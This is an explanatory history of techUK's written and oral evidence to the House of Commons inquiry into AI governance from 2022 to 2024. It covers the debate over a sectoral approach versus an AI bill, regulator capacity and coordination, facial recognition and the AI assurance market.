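# techUK's evidence to the Commons inquiry into the governance of artificial intelligence, 2022–2024

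## The inquiry and the evidence techUK gave

Between October 2022 and May 2024, a House of Commons select committee inquired into how the United Kingdom should govern artificial intelligence (AI). techUK, a trade association for technology companies, submitted written evidence (parliamentary reference GAI0045), and Katherine Holden, its head of data analytics, AI and digital identity, answered the MPs' questions on 25 January 2023. Holden backed the government's plan to leave AI to existing regulators, each applying common principles in its own field, and preferred this to a new Act of Parliament for AI. Her support depended on regulators getting more capacity, somebody making them work together, and British rules fitting with those of other countries.

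### The committee and its timetable

techUK gave its evidence to a select committee, a group of backbench MPs from several parties whom the House of Commons appoints to examine the spending, administration and policy of a government department. The committee began the inquiry as the Science and Technology Committee. The House renamed it the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in 2023, after the government set up a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Greg Clark, a Conservative former business secretary, chaired it, and six of its eleven members at the time of each report came from the governing party. A select committee can call for documents, question ministers and outside witnesses in public, and publish recommendations. It cannot make law or bind the government, which by convention answers each report within two months.

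The committee launched the inquiry on 20 October 2022. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *House of Commons select committee seeks evidence on AI regulation* reproduces most of the committee's questions to the public. The committee asked how to review decisions that involve AI and whether people had adequate ways to challenge them. It also asked which body or bodies should oversee AI, whether the country needed more legislation or better guidance, and what it could learn from other countries.

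Written evidence was due by 25 November 2022, and the inquiry received more than 100 submissions. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the deadline, so submissions that arrived on time were written just before AI regulation became a popular subject.

The committee then held nine days of public hearings between January and December 2023, with 33 witnesses. On 31 August 2023, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), which set out twelve challenges that any system of AI governance would have to meet. The government replied on 16 November. The committee published its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), on 28 May 2024, after a general election had been called. Five members, all Conservatives, had agreed the text on 23 May and addressed it to whichever party won. A Labour government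 replied on 10 January 2025, in the committee's *1st Special Report* (2025).

### techUK and its position before the inquiry

techUK dates from 2013. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the transcript of a House of Lords hearing, Holden called it the largest technology trade association in the UK. She put its membership at around 1,000, from FTSE 100 companies to start-ups, with about two-thirds of them small or medium-sized. By 2025, in techUK's *Growing the economy and growing the UK digital and tech ecosystem* (2025), the association counted more than 1,100. These are firms that make, sell and use AI and would have to obey any rules about it. They have an obvious interest in light regulation. The smaller ones also have an interest in clear regulation, since they can least afford staff to work out which rules apply to them. BT, Google and Microsoft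 sent their own witnesses to the committee a month after Holden appeared, so the largest companies did not depend on an association to speak for them.

techUK had set out its views well before the inquiry opened. In March 2022 the government was drafting a white paper on AI, a formal statement of policy that ministers publish before acting on it. techUK's short paper *Governance for an AI future* (2022) made four recommendations for what the white paper should include.

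The first was to sort uses of AI into tiers of risk and set obligations for each tier. AI is a general class of software, techUK argued, so a blanket set of conditions would cover supply-chain planning and pricing tools that can do little harm. It said the tiers should reflect how severe and how likely a harm would be. The harms it had in mind were physical and psychological injury, infringements of fundamental rights and damage to the environment.

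The second recommendation concerned who is responsible for a risk once it has been identified. Different people commission, build, market, run and monitor an AI system, and techUK wanted the government to state at which of these stages each risk could reasonably be dealt with. It argued that a developer can test a model against its expected use but cannot guarantee that customers will use it that way, and that the makers of general-purpose systems are the least able to predict where their products will be used.

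This argument has some merit, though it is also what one would expect from an association with developers among its members. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and AI, made the opposing case to the Lords in October 2023, on the same panel as Holden. He said that many of the risks of general-purpose models come from developers' upstream decisions, and that very few British regulators have the scope and powers to examine those decisions. If he is right, moving responsibility towards the user leaves nobody responsible for much of the risk.

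The other two recommendations were closer to what Holden would ask for in 2023. techUK wanted the government to foster a market in AI assurance, which is the testing, auditing and certifying of AI systems against stated standards. It also wanted any new measure to avoid repeating or contradicting existing regulation. Medicines and financial regulators already supervised AI products in their sectors, and the Equality Act 2010 and the Data Protection Act 2018 applied to AI even without an AI-specific law. techUK looked for consistency to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which the competition, data protection, communications and financial conduct regulators coordinate their work.

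### The policy techUK was answering

Ministers published a first version of their plan, a policy paper, on 18 July 2022. techUK's *Government proposals for UK AI regulation* (2022), a summary and comment from the same day, gives the outline. There would be no central AI regulator. Existing regulators would receive six principles and apply them within their own remits:

- ensure that AI is used safely;
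- ensure that it is technically secure and functions as designed;
- make sure that it is appropriately transparent and explainable;
- consider fairness;
- identify a legal person responsible for it;
- clarify how people can seek redress or contest a decision.

The government also planned no fixed definition of AI. It named two characteristics that it thought made AI a problem for regulators, adaptiveness and autonomy, and left each regulator to work out a more detailed definition for its own field. A system that adapts can be hard to explain, and one that acts on its own can make it unclear who is responsible for what it does.

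techUK was pleased. Sue Daley, its director of technology and innovation, welcomed the attention to context and the aim of avoiding duplication, both of which the association had asked for in March. She also urged the government to finish the white paper quickly, because companies were already adapting to proposals from other countries.

The government allowed ten weeks for comments, and techUK formally responded in the last week of September, according to its own notice (techUK, 2022). techUK's *DP5/22*, a reply to a discussion paper from the financial regulators, restates some of that response. The association had asked for a published review of existing rules on AI to find overlaps and gaps, and for formal structures to coordinate regulators, such as an expanded DRCF. It had also suggested smaller working groups for particular technologies such as live facial recognition, which matches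 faces on a live camera feed against a watchlist.

GAI0045 dates from the same months. It is the only submission from techUK in the committee's printed lists of written evidence, and its number roughly indicates its date. The next submission, GAI0046, came from two Oxford researchers, Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen, and Clark referred to a submission by Cohen by 25 January 2023. The closing date for evidence also suggests this timing. techUK almost certainly wrote GAI0045 after the July 2022 policy paper was published but before the white paper was. techUK's arguments as given here come from Holden's oral evidence and techUK's other papers, not from GAI0045 itself.

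The white paper, which ministers had promised by the end of 2022, appeared on 29 March 2023, nine weeks after Holden's appearance. It reduced the six July principles to five by combining two of them, and reworded the rest. AI should be safe, secure and robust; it should be as transparent and explainable as its use requires; it should be fair; somebody should oversee it and answer for it; and people should be able to contest its decisions and obtain redress. Ministers did not intend to give the principles legal force at first. Regulators would interpret and apply them, supported by some central functions in government. This was close enough to the July plan for Holden's evidence to remain relevant, but she was commenting on a draft, and the committee went on to judge the finished policy.

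### The hearing of 25 January 2023

Holden and Dr Manish Patel made up the second panel on the first day of public hearings. The Science and Technology Committee published the transcript as *Oral evidence* (2023). Clark began the morning by saying that he had asked ChatGPT to suggest three questions for a committee inquiry into regulating AI, and that the results were uncannily similar to the committee's own.

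The first panel, Osborne and Cohen, then discussed some alarming risks. Osborne said that the AI arms race was literal because AI is a military technology. He also raised the possibility that a civilian system could eliminate all human life along with the competition. When techUK's turn came, one MP mentioned the "apocalyptic things" they had just heard about, and another spoke of a dystopian future in which the machines take over. This was the context for much of what Holden said about bottled water and banking fraud.

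She joined by video link. Patel, who attended in person, ran Jiva.ai, a company that helps people without technical training build AI tools for healthcare. The panel took questions 55 to 96, and the first fourteen went to Patel. He agreed with Holden on almost everything about regulation, but they differed in their access to government. Holden had met officials of the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and other teams "many times" about the coming white paper. Patel described himself as far too small for the government to consult, and had contributed only through his own trade body, the BioIndustry Association.

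Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked Holden at question 92 what she would like to see in the white paper. Holden named four things:

1. regulators with enough capacity to concentrate on high-risk uses of AI, such as live facial recognition;
2. formal structures to keep regulators coherent and coordinated;
3. an effective market in AI assurance, which the government should encourage and oversee;
4. UK regulation compatible with other approaches around the world.

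The emphasis had changed since the recommendations of March 2022. The list still included the assurance market, and the earlier concern about duplication had become a request for coordination. Regulators' capacity now came first and international compatibility last, though neither had been among the four earlier headings. Dividing responsibility between developers and users was no longer on the list. The change makes sense because the government had chosen in July 2022 to rely on existing regulators, and the question for techUK was now whether those regulators could do the job.

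### The claim about GDP

Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative MP, asked Holden at question 69 what excited her about AI in the British economy. Holden replied that techUK expected AI to increase UK GDP by 10% by the end of 2030. She said about 30% of businesses in finance and law had adopted some form of AI, compared with about 12% in retail and hospitality. She also gave the example of Ocado, an online grocer and techUK member. During the pandemic, an algorithm there had calculated that leaving bottled water off the vans would free enough space to serve 6,000 more customers a week.

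A few questions later Aaron Bell, another Conservative, returned to the 10% figure. He called it "quite a remarkable claim", since it meant an extra 1% of growth a year for eight years in a country that had long struggled to get much above 1.5%. (With compounding it is nearer 1.2% a year, so he slightly understated the growth she was claiming.) Holden said that the figure came from research conducted on behalf of the government, which she did not name, and that there were quick wins available if the UK got its regulation right. Bell then asked how much of recent growth was already due to AI, but she did not have that number. Clark asked her to write to the committee on both points, and she agreed.

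No such letter appears among the inquiry's publications. The UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* page lists two letters, both between the chair and the Secretary of State in November 2023. Holden may have written privately, but the 10% figure can't be checked against any public source. It therefore deserves little weight, though none of her four requests depends on it.

### One appearance or two

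techUK gave oral evidence to this inquiry once. A second transcript, number 13693 in Parliament's series, can give the impression of a return visit, since Holden appears in it answering questions about AI regulation beside Birtwistle and Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute. Birtwistle had also appeared before the Commons committee, in May 2023, which adds to the confusion. But 13693 is the Lords hearing of 17 October 2023, part of the Communications and Digital Committee's separate inquiry into large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. By that date the white paper had been out for six months, and Holden told the Lords that techUK broadly supported it, provided that the regulators got more money.

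## Whether the UK needed an AI law

Holden did not want Parliament to write a law specifically about AI, at least for now. She argued that the harm AI does depends on where people use it, that existing regulators already know those settings and their rules, and that relying on these regulators would be quicker than passing a bill. The committee agreed with most of this in August 2023 but still recommended a bill. In May 2024 it asked only that the next government be ready to introduce one.

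### Harm depends on context

Holden's main example was live facial recognition. Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative MP, suggested to her that the police might use it to find an abducted child in a football crowd. Dawn Butler raised the case of Randall Reid, whom American police had jailed for almost a week over a robbery he was nowhere near. The technology may be much the same in both cases. Holden told the Science and Technology Committee that the opportunities in this field were "very narrow and context-specific", and that regulators should decide which uses were high-risk and govern those. A general AI statute would have to treat the uses alike or list them individually, and she thought any fixed list would date quickly.

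The morning's other witnesses supported her on this. Michael Osborne doubted that anyone would arrive at a single definition of AI and said that governance had to consider each application on its merits. Manish Patel said that around 93% of people working in AI used some kind of neural network, so a law built around that technique would miss a better one that came along later. His argument is a good one against regulating a technique but less good against having an AI law at all, since a law can regulate uses or outcomes instead.

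Context is also less help with general-purpose models, which one company builds and thousands of others put to uses it never planned. Michael Birtwistle's objection about developers' upstream decisions applies here, because a fault in the model turns up in every sector at once. In written evidence, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank, and the Cambridge researcher Richard Moulange asked the government to consider whether it needed more "cross-cutting and anticipatory regulation", according to CLTR's summary of the submission, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took from the same submission several ways in which AI might threaten security: new biological or chemical weapons, unintended military escalation and the weakening of nuclear deterrence. None of these falls clearly to a regulator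 of banks, medicines or broadcasting. Whittlestone and Moulange did not want to scrap the sectoral approach, but they also recommended a wider set of institutions around the regulators to lend them expertise and look for gaps.

Holden had little to say about risks of this kind. When Metcalfe asked her how governments could avoid a future in which the machines take over, she pointed to better-resourced regulators and a working group on facial recognition, and said, "That is how we stop that dystopian future." This was a sensible answer about policing, but it did not really address the question. The reason may be that ChatGPT was then eight weeks old and most techUK members were using AI for more routine purposes.

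### What existing regulators know

In answer to question 84, Holden said she trusted existing regulators because they understand how organisations in their sectors use AI and what can go wrong. She added that they know the current rules best, so they can tell where those rules need adding to.

Patel's evidence on healthcare supports her view. He explained that a company selling an AI diagnostic tool to the National Health Service must first take it through clinical trials and get approval from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates it as a medical device. He described an algorithm that seemed to find breast cancer in scans with great accuracy. When a company examined how it worked, it found that the algorithm was reading the diagnosis, which had already been printed in one corner of the image. A regulator that requires clinical evidence has a fair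 chance of catching such a flaw without an AI Act. But Patel said that, in his experience, the people who do the checking did not always have the skills to understand what they were looking at.

But healthcare is a favourable case, because it has a single strong regulator that can keep a product off the market. Responsibility is much less clear in Holden's own example, police use of facial recognition. She named the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and "probably the Home Office", the ministry responsible for policing. None of them has to approve a product before anyone may use it, as the MHRA does.

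A regulator can also understand a harm but have no legal power to stop it, and only Parliament can grant that power. Holden did not deny this. She wanted the government to map the existing rules so that it could find and fill the gaps, and when Butler pressed her on facial recognition she said that this might be an area for "future regulation". She wanted the government to start with the regulators, find out what they could not do, and then make rules for particular uses where needed, so she did not oppose all legislation.

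### "We can start tomorrow"

At question 91, Holden argued that an AI-specific law would take longer because it "would have to go through Parliament and the legal processes that come with that", whereas with existing structures "we can start tomorrow". Holden said that as soon as the white paper was out, the government could bring the regulators together and have them identify the high-risk uses.

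The timeline of the European Union (EU) AI Act offers some support for her view of legislation. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and negotiators reached political agreement in December 2023. When the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee finished its final report in May 2024, it expected the Act to apply in full only from about June 2026.

The British alternative was not especially quick either. The government promised in its March 2023 white paper to give regulators initial guidance on the principles within six months, but took more than ten, publishing it on 6 February 2024. It then asked 14 regulators to set out their plans for AI by the end of April, fifteen months after Holden had spoken of regulators starting tomorrow. Four national health bodies, including the MHRA, had already launched a joint advice service for developers and users of AI on 7 March 2023,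 three weeks before the white paper came out. So Holden was right that regulators could begin at once, and the delay was mostly in central government.

A bigger weakness in her argument was that regulators could start work under their existing powers while Parliament considered a bill, which is roughly what the committee later proposed.

### The bill the committee wanted

In its interim report, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the sectoral approach "a sensible starting point" because new regulators take time to set up, which was close to Holden's reasoning. The committee welcomed the white paper as a first effort but thought the government already risked falling behind the technology.

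The King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for legislation, was due in November 2023 and would open the last session before a general election. If the government left AI out, the committee thought a new law was unlikely before late 2025, nearly three years after the white paper. In the meantime, it thought, other legislation such as the EU's AI Act might become the de facto standard and be hard to displace. The committee therefore called for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the new session, whereas Holden had treated the slowness of Parliament as a reason to do without one.

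The bill could have been short, since the only provision the committee specified was a due-regard duty, which would require existing regulators to take the white paper's principles into account. The government had already said in the white paper that it expected to introduce this duty "when parliamentary time allows". Such a duty tells a public body what to consider when making a decision but does not dictate the outcome. The Equality Act 2010, for example, requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. Under the AI version, a financial regulator writing rules on automated lending would have to consider whether customers could contest a refusal, but could still decide not to require lenders to allow it. The duty would not ban any product, create a regulator or place direct obligations on companies that make or use AI.

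This disagreement is small in light of techUK's evidence. Holden objected to a single statute that defined AI and regulated it centrally. The committee's minimum bill would have kept the system she preferred and given its regulators a firmer instruction. She could not comment on the duty because the government had not yet proposed it when she gave evidence.

A trade association might still have had reasons to be wary. MPs and peers can amend a bill, and the committee allowed for "any further requirements that may emerge". It also wanted the government to find out whether regulators needed new powers, which in practice would be powers over companies.

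The committee's argument for acting quickly because of the parliamentary calendar was sound, but its argument about the EU is harder to follow, at least for a bill this limited. A British law requiring regulators to consider five principles would give other governments little to copy, and it would not change what a company had to do to sell in Europe. To compete with the AI Act as an international model, the UK would have needed a much more substantial law, of the kind that techUK did oppose.

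The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, told another Commons committee on 4 July 2023 that the government could "probably do lots of this without legislation", beginning with safety tests on the models. The inquiry's members agreed their interim report fifteen days later, so they knew they were asking for legislation he did not think urgent.

### How the committee used evidence from industry

The interim report names Holden twice, quoting her oral evidence once on coordinating regulators and once on the EU's AI Act. Neither quotation concerns whether the UK needed its own AI law. GAI0045 appears only in the list of written submissions.

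The committee sought industry's view of the British approach from two of the largest companies. Jen Gennai of Google favoured "a principles-based approach" that supported innovation while keeping guardrails. Hugh Milward of Microsoft UK liked the idea of principles that would hold however the technology developed. Google wrote in its evidence that AI was too important not to regulate, and "too important not to regulate well". These views agree with techUK's but add little weight to its case, since the companies had the same interest in flexible rules.

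Gennai and Milward appeared before the Science and Technology Committee on 22 February 2023, five weeks before the white paper came out. Like Holden, they can only have been supporting the general idea or the July 2022 draft. The committee nevertheless put these remarks in its discussion of the white paper and called them supportive. Birtwistle's evidence is more useful because he spoke in May, when he could read the finished policy, and did not represent the companies it would affect. He saw "a lot of advantages to the context-specific approach" and thought the difficulty would lie in carrying it out.

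The committee did warn about industry's motives, in a passage on calls to pause the development of AI. It wrote that nobody can responsibly ignore the leaders of AI companies when they say new regulation is essential, but that firms with an advantageous position have been known to defend it "against market insurgents through regulation". This is a fair point, and techUK's many small members might well have agreed with it. But the committee gave no similar warning about firms that ask for fewer or looser rules, although Gennai, Milward and Holden were all nearer to that position.

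In the final report, techUK appears only in the lists of witnesses and submissions. The committee still used evidence from industry, quoting Milward again on the EU's Act and another trade body, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, on the costs of complying with it. techUK's absence from the text probably reflects a shift in the inquiry's focus. Its last hearings, from October to December 2023, were with regulators, officials and ministers, and much of the new material in the final report comes from them.

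Counting citations is a poor way to measure influence. The committee did not footnote its conclusions, so the text does not show whose argument persuaded it that the sectoral approach was a sensible start. techUK had other ways to reach committee members. Big Innovation Centre's *Feedback on the AI White Paper* (2023) lists techUK's deputy chief executive, Anthony Walker, among the people who gave evidence to an informal parliamentary group on AI on 13 June 2023. Metcalfe, who co-chaired the group, had questioned Holden in January and would chair the meeting that agreed the final report.

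### From a bill to being ready for one

The King's Speech of 7 November 2023 contained no AI bill. Nine days later, in a reply quoted in the final report, the government told the committee that "rather than rushing to legislate" it wanted to learn about the capabilities and risks of AI models while it considered what to do.

Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, confirmed to the committee on 13 December that there would be no bill before the election, partly because of how long it would take to become law. The committee had warned in August that time would run out. Donelan said that "every Government will have to legislate eventually", but that ministers did not want to rush it and get it wrong.

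In February 2024, responding to the public consultation on the white paper, the government said when it would legislate. It had in mind a law for the most capable general-purpose models, and it would bring one forward only if:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate;
- it had found measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way;
- it was not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary commitments effectively;
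- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks.

The committee had proposed a due-regard duty for regulators, who would have applied it within their sectors. The government was now considering a different law, which would place obligations on the developers of a few very capable models, regardless of how the models were used. In April the Financial Times reported that officials had begun drafting legislation of this kind.

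The voluntary commitments were already in some doubt. Nine leading developers had agreed in November 2023 to work with governments on testing their models before release. The committee noted an April 2024 Politico report that only Google DeepMind had given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access to its models. It said it was concerned, and asked the government to name any company that had refused access. It did not say that the government's third condition might be close to being met.

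The committee's position on legislation was mild, and Holden could have agreed with nearly all of it. The committee recommended that the next government "stand ready" to introduce an AI-specific law if regulators, existing legislation and voluntary commitments proved insufficient. It also asked for more detail on what would trigger a decision, such as the computing power used to train a model, and for a quarterly review of whether the triggers had been met. It mentioned its earlier call for a due-regard duty but did not repeat it. In its press release, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the committee called the sectoral approach right.

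The election is a simpler explanation for the softer line than party, because no session remained in which to pass a bill. Only five members, all Conservatives, were present to agree the final text, and four of them had also agreed the interim report, which called for a bill.

Elsewhere in the final report, the committee went much further than it had in 2023. It wanted the government and regulators to require independent testing of AI tools before organisations use them. It said developers and deployers should have to publish statistics on bias in their tools' outputs, much as employers report on gender pay gaps. It also wanted future governments to settle some questions of liability by statute instead of leaving them to the courts. Some of these proposals would almost certainly need legislation, which, unlike the due-regard duty, would bind companies directly. The committee did not explain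 how the proposals fitted with its advice merely to stand ready.

The government was meanwhile willing to legislate against a single harm. In May 2024 it amended its Criminal Justice Bill to make it an offence to create sexually explicit deepfakes (fabricated but realistic images) of people who had not consented. Holden's approach allows for narrow rules like this one within a general law. But Parliament was dissolved for the election before the bill became law.

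Labour won that election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech of 17 July 2024 repeated the aim in vaguer terms, but the accompanying list of bills included none on AI. Labour's plan, like the one the Conservatives had outlined in February, was aimed at the makers of models. Holden had argued against a statute on the grounds that harm depends on use and that sectoral regulators understand use, but that is no reason to leave alone a developer whose model is used in every sector. The committee had thought a new law unlikely before late 2025, and at the end of that year there was still no government AI bill before Parliament.

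## What regulators would need: capacity, coordination and a search for gaps

Without an AI law, rules on AI in Britain have to come from regulators that Parliament created for other purposes. Holden told the Science and Technology Committee that it was therefore "integral" for them to have enough capacity. She also wanted them to coordinate formally, and somebody to look for gaps in the existing rules. The committee and the government came to agree on all of this in principle. But when the government offered regulators £10 million in February 2024, the committee called the sum "clearly insufficient".

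### Too few people

Holden used "capacity" mainly to mean that regulators should be able to identify high-risk uses of AI and have time to deal with them. The EU's AI Act lists such uses, so European regulators have a starting point. Under the flexible approach techUK wanted, a British regulator has to work out its own list and keep it current on top of its ordinary duties.

Metcalfe asked whether regulators had the expertise and capacity to handle AI. Patel, who knew the problem from healthcare, said that the expertise existed but "we just do not have enough people on it", though earlier in the session he had been less confident about regulators' skills. He did not want the MHRA, the medicines regulator, to grow to 1,000 people, and suggested that it share the work with university experts. That would be cheaper than hiring, but in a small field some of those academics will have helped to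 develop the products under review.

Holden agreed with him, but neither gave a figure for the shortage. She did not say how much money regulators needed or where it should come from, and no MP asked her. The obvious sources were taxpayers and the industry, which includes techUK's members.

### A map of the rules

Holden also complained of too much guidance, much of it overlapping. She said it confused techUK's smaller members, who lacked the staff to interpret it all, and that it stifled innovation.

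The argument is plausible. A start-up selling recruitment software has to satisfy both the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), on data protection, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, on discrimination. Working out what both require takes about as long for a firm of ten people as for one of ten thousand. However, Holden gave no estimate of the cost. Some overlap is also useful, because a hiring tool can handle personal data lawfully and still discriminate. In that case, a small firm would benefit more from one clear explanation of the rules than from having fewer rules.

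techUK's remedy was the mapping exercise it had asked for in 2022, though Holden thought finding the gaps mattered more than finding the overlaps. Metcalfe asked whether a single department or regulator should then take charge of AI. Holden preferred the existing mixture "as long as things do not fall through the cracks". She suggested that one body, perhaps the Office for AI, the government's AI policy unit, should oversee the mapping and bring together the regulators concerned with each gap. One of them might take the lead on each application. For the meetings she repeated techUK's earlier idea of an expanded DRCF, the digital regulators' joint forum, with smaller working groups.

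She admitted that this would need adjusting in practice. The main difficulty is that a convener cannot make regulators agree, and a lead regulator still has only its own powers.

### The test case: live facial recognition

Holden used police facial recognition to show how her method would work. She named three bodies for the working group: the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, the ICO and the Home Office. Only the ICO belonged to the DRCF, so the forum would have had to expand a great deal. The Home Office is not a regulator, and it has an interest in the police catching criminals. The government also had a data protection bill before Parliament that would have abolished the commissioner's post, although neither that bill nor its successor became law.

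She said the group might find a gap, but not what it might be. The Court of Appeal had already identified one in August 2020. It ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The ICO can tell a police force how to handle images of faces, but who belongs on a watchlist is a question about police powers, so a meeting of regulators probably could not have settled it.

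Holden opposed a complete ban, which she said was mostly what Europe was choosing. She thought a ban would stifle innovation and rule out good uses, such as finding missing children or identifying mental illness. The mental illness example is weak because she had just said that the discussion should be confined to policing, and a ban on police use would not affect a clinic. The missing children example is not much stronger, since the European Commission's draft of the AI Act already made an exception for such searches.

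Dawn Butler thought Holden sounded "quite excited" about facial recognition, and said she was sceptical and scared. She had no objection to looking for a known person in a crowd, but said this was very different from identifying somebody the police had decided was a criminal. She cited the wrongful arrest of Randall Reid and asked whether regulation could remove bias and discrimination from the technology.

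Holden in effect answered no, saying that bias was part of all training data and that developers could reduce it but not eliminate it. She agreed that the police could not use the technology as they had in Reid's case. Michael Osborne, whose company works with the Scottish police on processing case reports, had gone further that morning, calling the kind of policing Butler described "a no-go area" for AI.

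In Reid's case, police in Louisiana had run a still from a shop's security camera through matching software. Neither Butler nor Holden mentioned that this was not live facial recognition. The working group on live facial recognition that Holden proposed could have done its job perfectly without affecting the practice that put Reid in jail.

Tests of the Metropolitan Police's software offer a better answer to Butler's question than the one she got. The National Physical Laboratory, which the force commissioned to run the tests, reported in April 2023 that bias depended on how the police set the software. It found no statistically significant difference in errors between ethnic groups at a strict setting, but at looser settings the software wrongly flagged Black people more often. A regulator with the legal power to require a strict setting could therefore limit this kind of bias without first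 finding unbiased data.

Police use grew before that question was settled. In August 2025 the Home Office announced ten new facial recognition vans for seven forces. In December it opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies, including a single body to oversee them. In January 2026, with the consultation still open, ministers said they would increase the number of vans to 50.

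This lends some support to Holden's view that narrow rules can follow once the government has found a gap. But nearly three years after her evidence, the government was only consulting on a problem that a court had described in 2020. It was also proposing new legislation and a new oversight body, whereas she had hoped to get a long way by coordinating existing bodies.

### What the committee took up

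In its interim report of August 2023, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee quoted Holden's proposal for an expanded DRCF and a similar one from RELX, an information and analytics company, which wanted every regulator likely to issue rules or guidance on AI to take part in the forum. The committee also said that submissions from ADS, a trade body for aerospace and defence, and the cyber security firm NCC Group had praised the DRCF. It did not recommend expanding the forum, but concluded that its twelve challenges might require "a more well-developed central coordinating function" than the government had planned.

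The committee recommended a gap analysis covering regulators' resources and capacity and whether any of them needed new powers. This resembles techUK's mapping exercise, but techUK wanted to survey the rules rather than the regulators, partly to spare firms from duplication.

The government had already included gap analysis among the central functions it proposed in the March 2023 white paper, so techUK should not be credited with the recommendation. techUK may have had more influence on the white paper, since it had asked for a review of this kind in September 2022 and had met officials many times. But the idea is fairly obvious for anybody planning to rely on a dozen or more regulators. Dame Melanie Dawes, chief executive of the communications regulator Ofcom, later told the committee that she too wanted the government to look for gaps.

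### The government's answer of February 2024

The government responded to its white paper consultation on 6 February 2024. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), ministers accepted most of what Holden had asked for:

- The department would work with regulators to review gaps in their powers and remits.
- A steering committee of officials and key regulators would coordinate their work, starting by spring 2024.
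- A new team in the department would keep a register of AI risks, partly to find those that fell between regulators.
- The DRCF would run a pilot advice service, the AI and Digital Hub, for innovators whose questions concerned more than one regulator.

The last of these helped small firms most directly, since it gave them one place to ask questions. But the service came from the DRCF's four existing members, so a company selling software to police forces or hospitals would still have had to get much of its advice elsewhere.

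The department also asked regulators how their current ability to deal with AI compared with what they thought they needed. This was sensible, and Holden's evidence had lacked any such estimate. But the government announced the £10 million on the same day, before it had the answers.

By then central government had largely dealt with its own staff shortage. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had around 20 people working on AI in February 2023 and more than 160 by the end of that year, including the AI Safety Institute. It planned to have over 270 in 2024. It also dropped the name of the Office for AI, which Holden had suggested as convener, because AI had become central to the whole department.

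### Was £10 million enough?

The money was for research and practical tools, which regulators would develop together. It was part of a package of more than £100 million, of which £80 million went to nine new AI research hubs.

In its final report, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee calculated that splitting the £10 million equally among the 14 regulators that the government had asked for plans would give each about £714,000, or roughly 0.0085% of Microsoft's reported annual UK turnover. That comparison is not very informative, because most of Microsoft's turnover has nothing to do with AI and a regulator does not need to match the income of the companies it supervises. Salaries are a more useful comparison. Each share might pay for eight or ten specialists for a year, which would help a small regulator, but only temporarily.

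The better evidence came from the regulators. Dawes said that the Treasury had held Ofcom to a flat cash budget for many years, and that Ofcom would need new resources if the government asked it to do more on AI. Ofcom was also taking on new duties under the Online Safety Act 2023 at the time. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the government on ethics in public office, reported that limited funds were slowing some regulators' response to AI.

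The committee wanted the next government to provide more money and to consider a one-off or recurring levy on industry. Holden had not suggested a levy, and techUK's members would presumably have paid much of it. A levy would not have helped every regulator equally. The Financial Conduct Authority is already funded entirely by fees from the firms it regulates, and the ICO by a mixture of fees and government grant. Ofcom also charges fees, but the Treasury caps its spending, so a levy would help it little unless the Treasury also raised the cap.

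The committee wanted the steering committee to be able to direct regulators where their remits overlapped, while respecting their independence. Those two aims conflict, and the committee did not say which should prevail. In late May, with spring nearly over, it still described the steering committee as something the government "will establish". It also widened the gap analysis to include overlaps, which brought it closer to techUK's version, and suggested joint investigations and simpler referrals between regulators. But it noted that the outgoing Parliament had no time left to change any regulator's powers, and told the next government to finish and publish the analysis.

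The shortage continued after the election. In January 2025 the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the Labour government, again recommended funding regulators to build up their AI capabilities and said some of the needs were urgent.

### A market in AI assurance

Holden's remaining domestic request was for the government to encourage and oversee a market in AI assurance. She gave it a single clause in her evidence, and no MP followed it up.

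In such a market, companies that make or buy AI systems pay outside firms to check them. This could reduce regulators' work, since they could check the testers instead of examining every product. But the company being tested is often the one paying the tester, and it has an interest in a favourable result. Overseeing the market therefore matters at least as much as encouraging it, because a certificate is worth little if nobody checks the firm that issued it.

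The government began by providing information about AI assurance. It worked with techUK to launch the Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques, a collection of examples, in 2023, and published an introduction to the subject in February 2024. In November 2024 the department counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the UK, of which only 84 specialised in it. In September 2025 the government followed with a plan for independent assurance, which included an £11 million innovation fund and a consortium to work on a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for the profession.

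techUK has a formal part in this. In 2026 it announced, in techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, that it would lead the consortium's industry advisory group. The association says that investors now require evidence of assurance before they put money in, that insurers take it into account, and that buyers are starting to write AI governance into contracts. It gives no figures for any of this there, and some of its members stand to gain from the trade. Its new role also means that an association of companies whose products need checking will help to shape how the checkers work. Their technical knowledge is useful, but it is a reason for the government to keep the final say over standards.

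Most demand for assurance is still voluntary. The committee's proposal for compulsory independent testing before organisations use AI tools would probably do more for the market than any code of ethics, but techUK had asked for encouragement and oversight, not compulsion. Businesses also remain unsure what good assurance looks like. techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package*, an analysis of the government's plans for getting each sector to use AI, still lists "governance and assurance uncertainty" among the common barriers, alongside skills shortages and access to data.

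## Fitting UK rules with those of other countries

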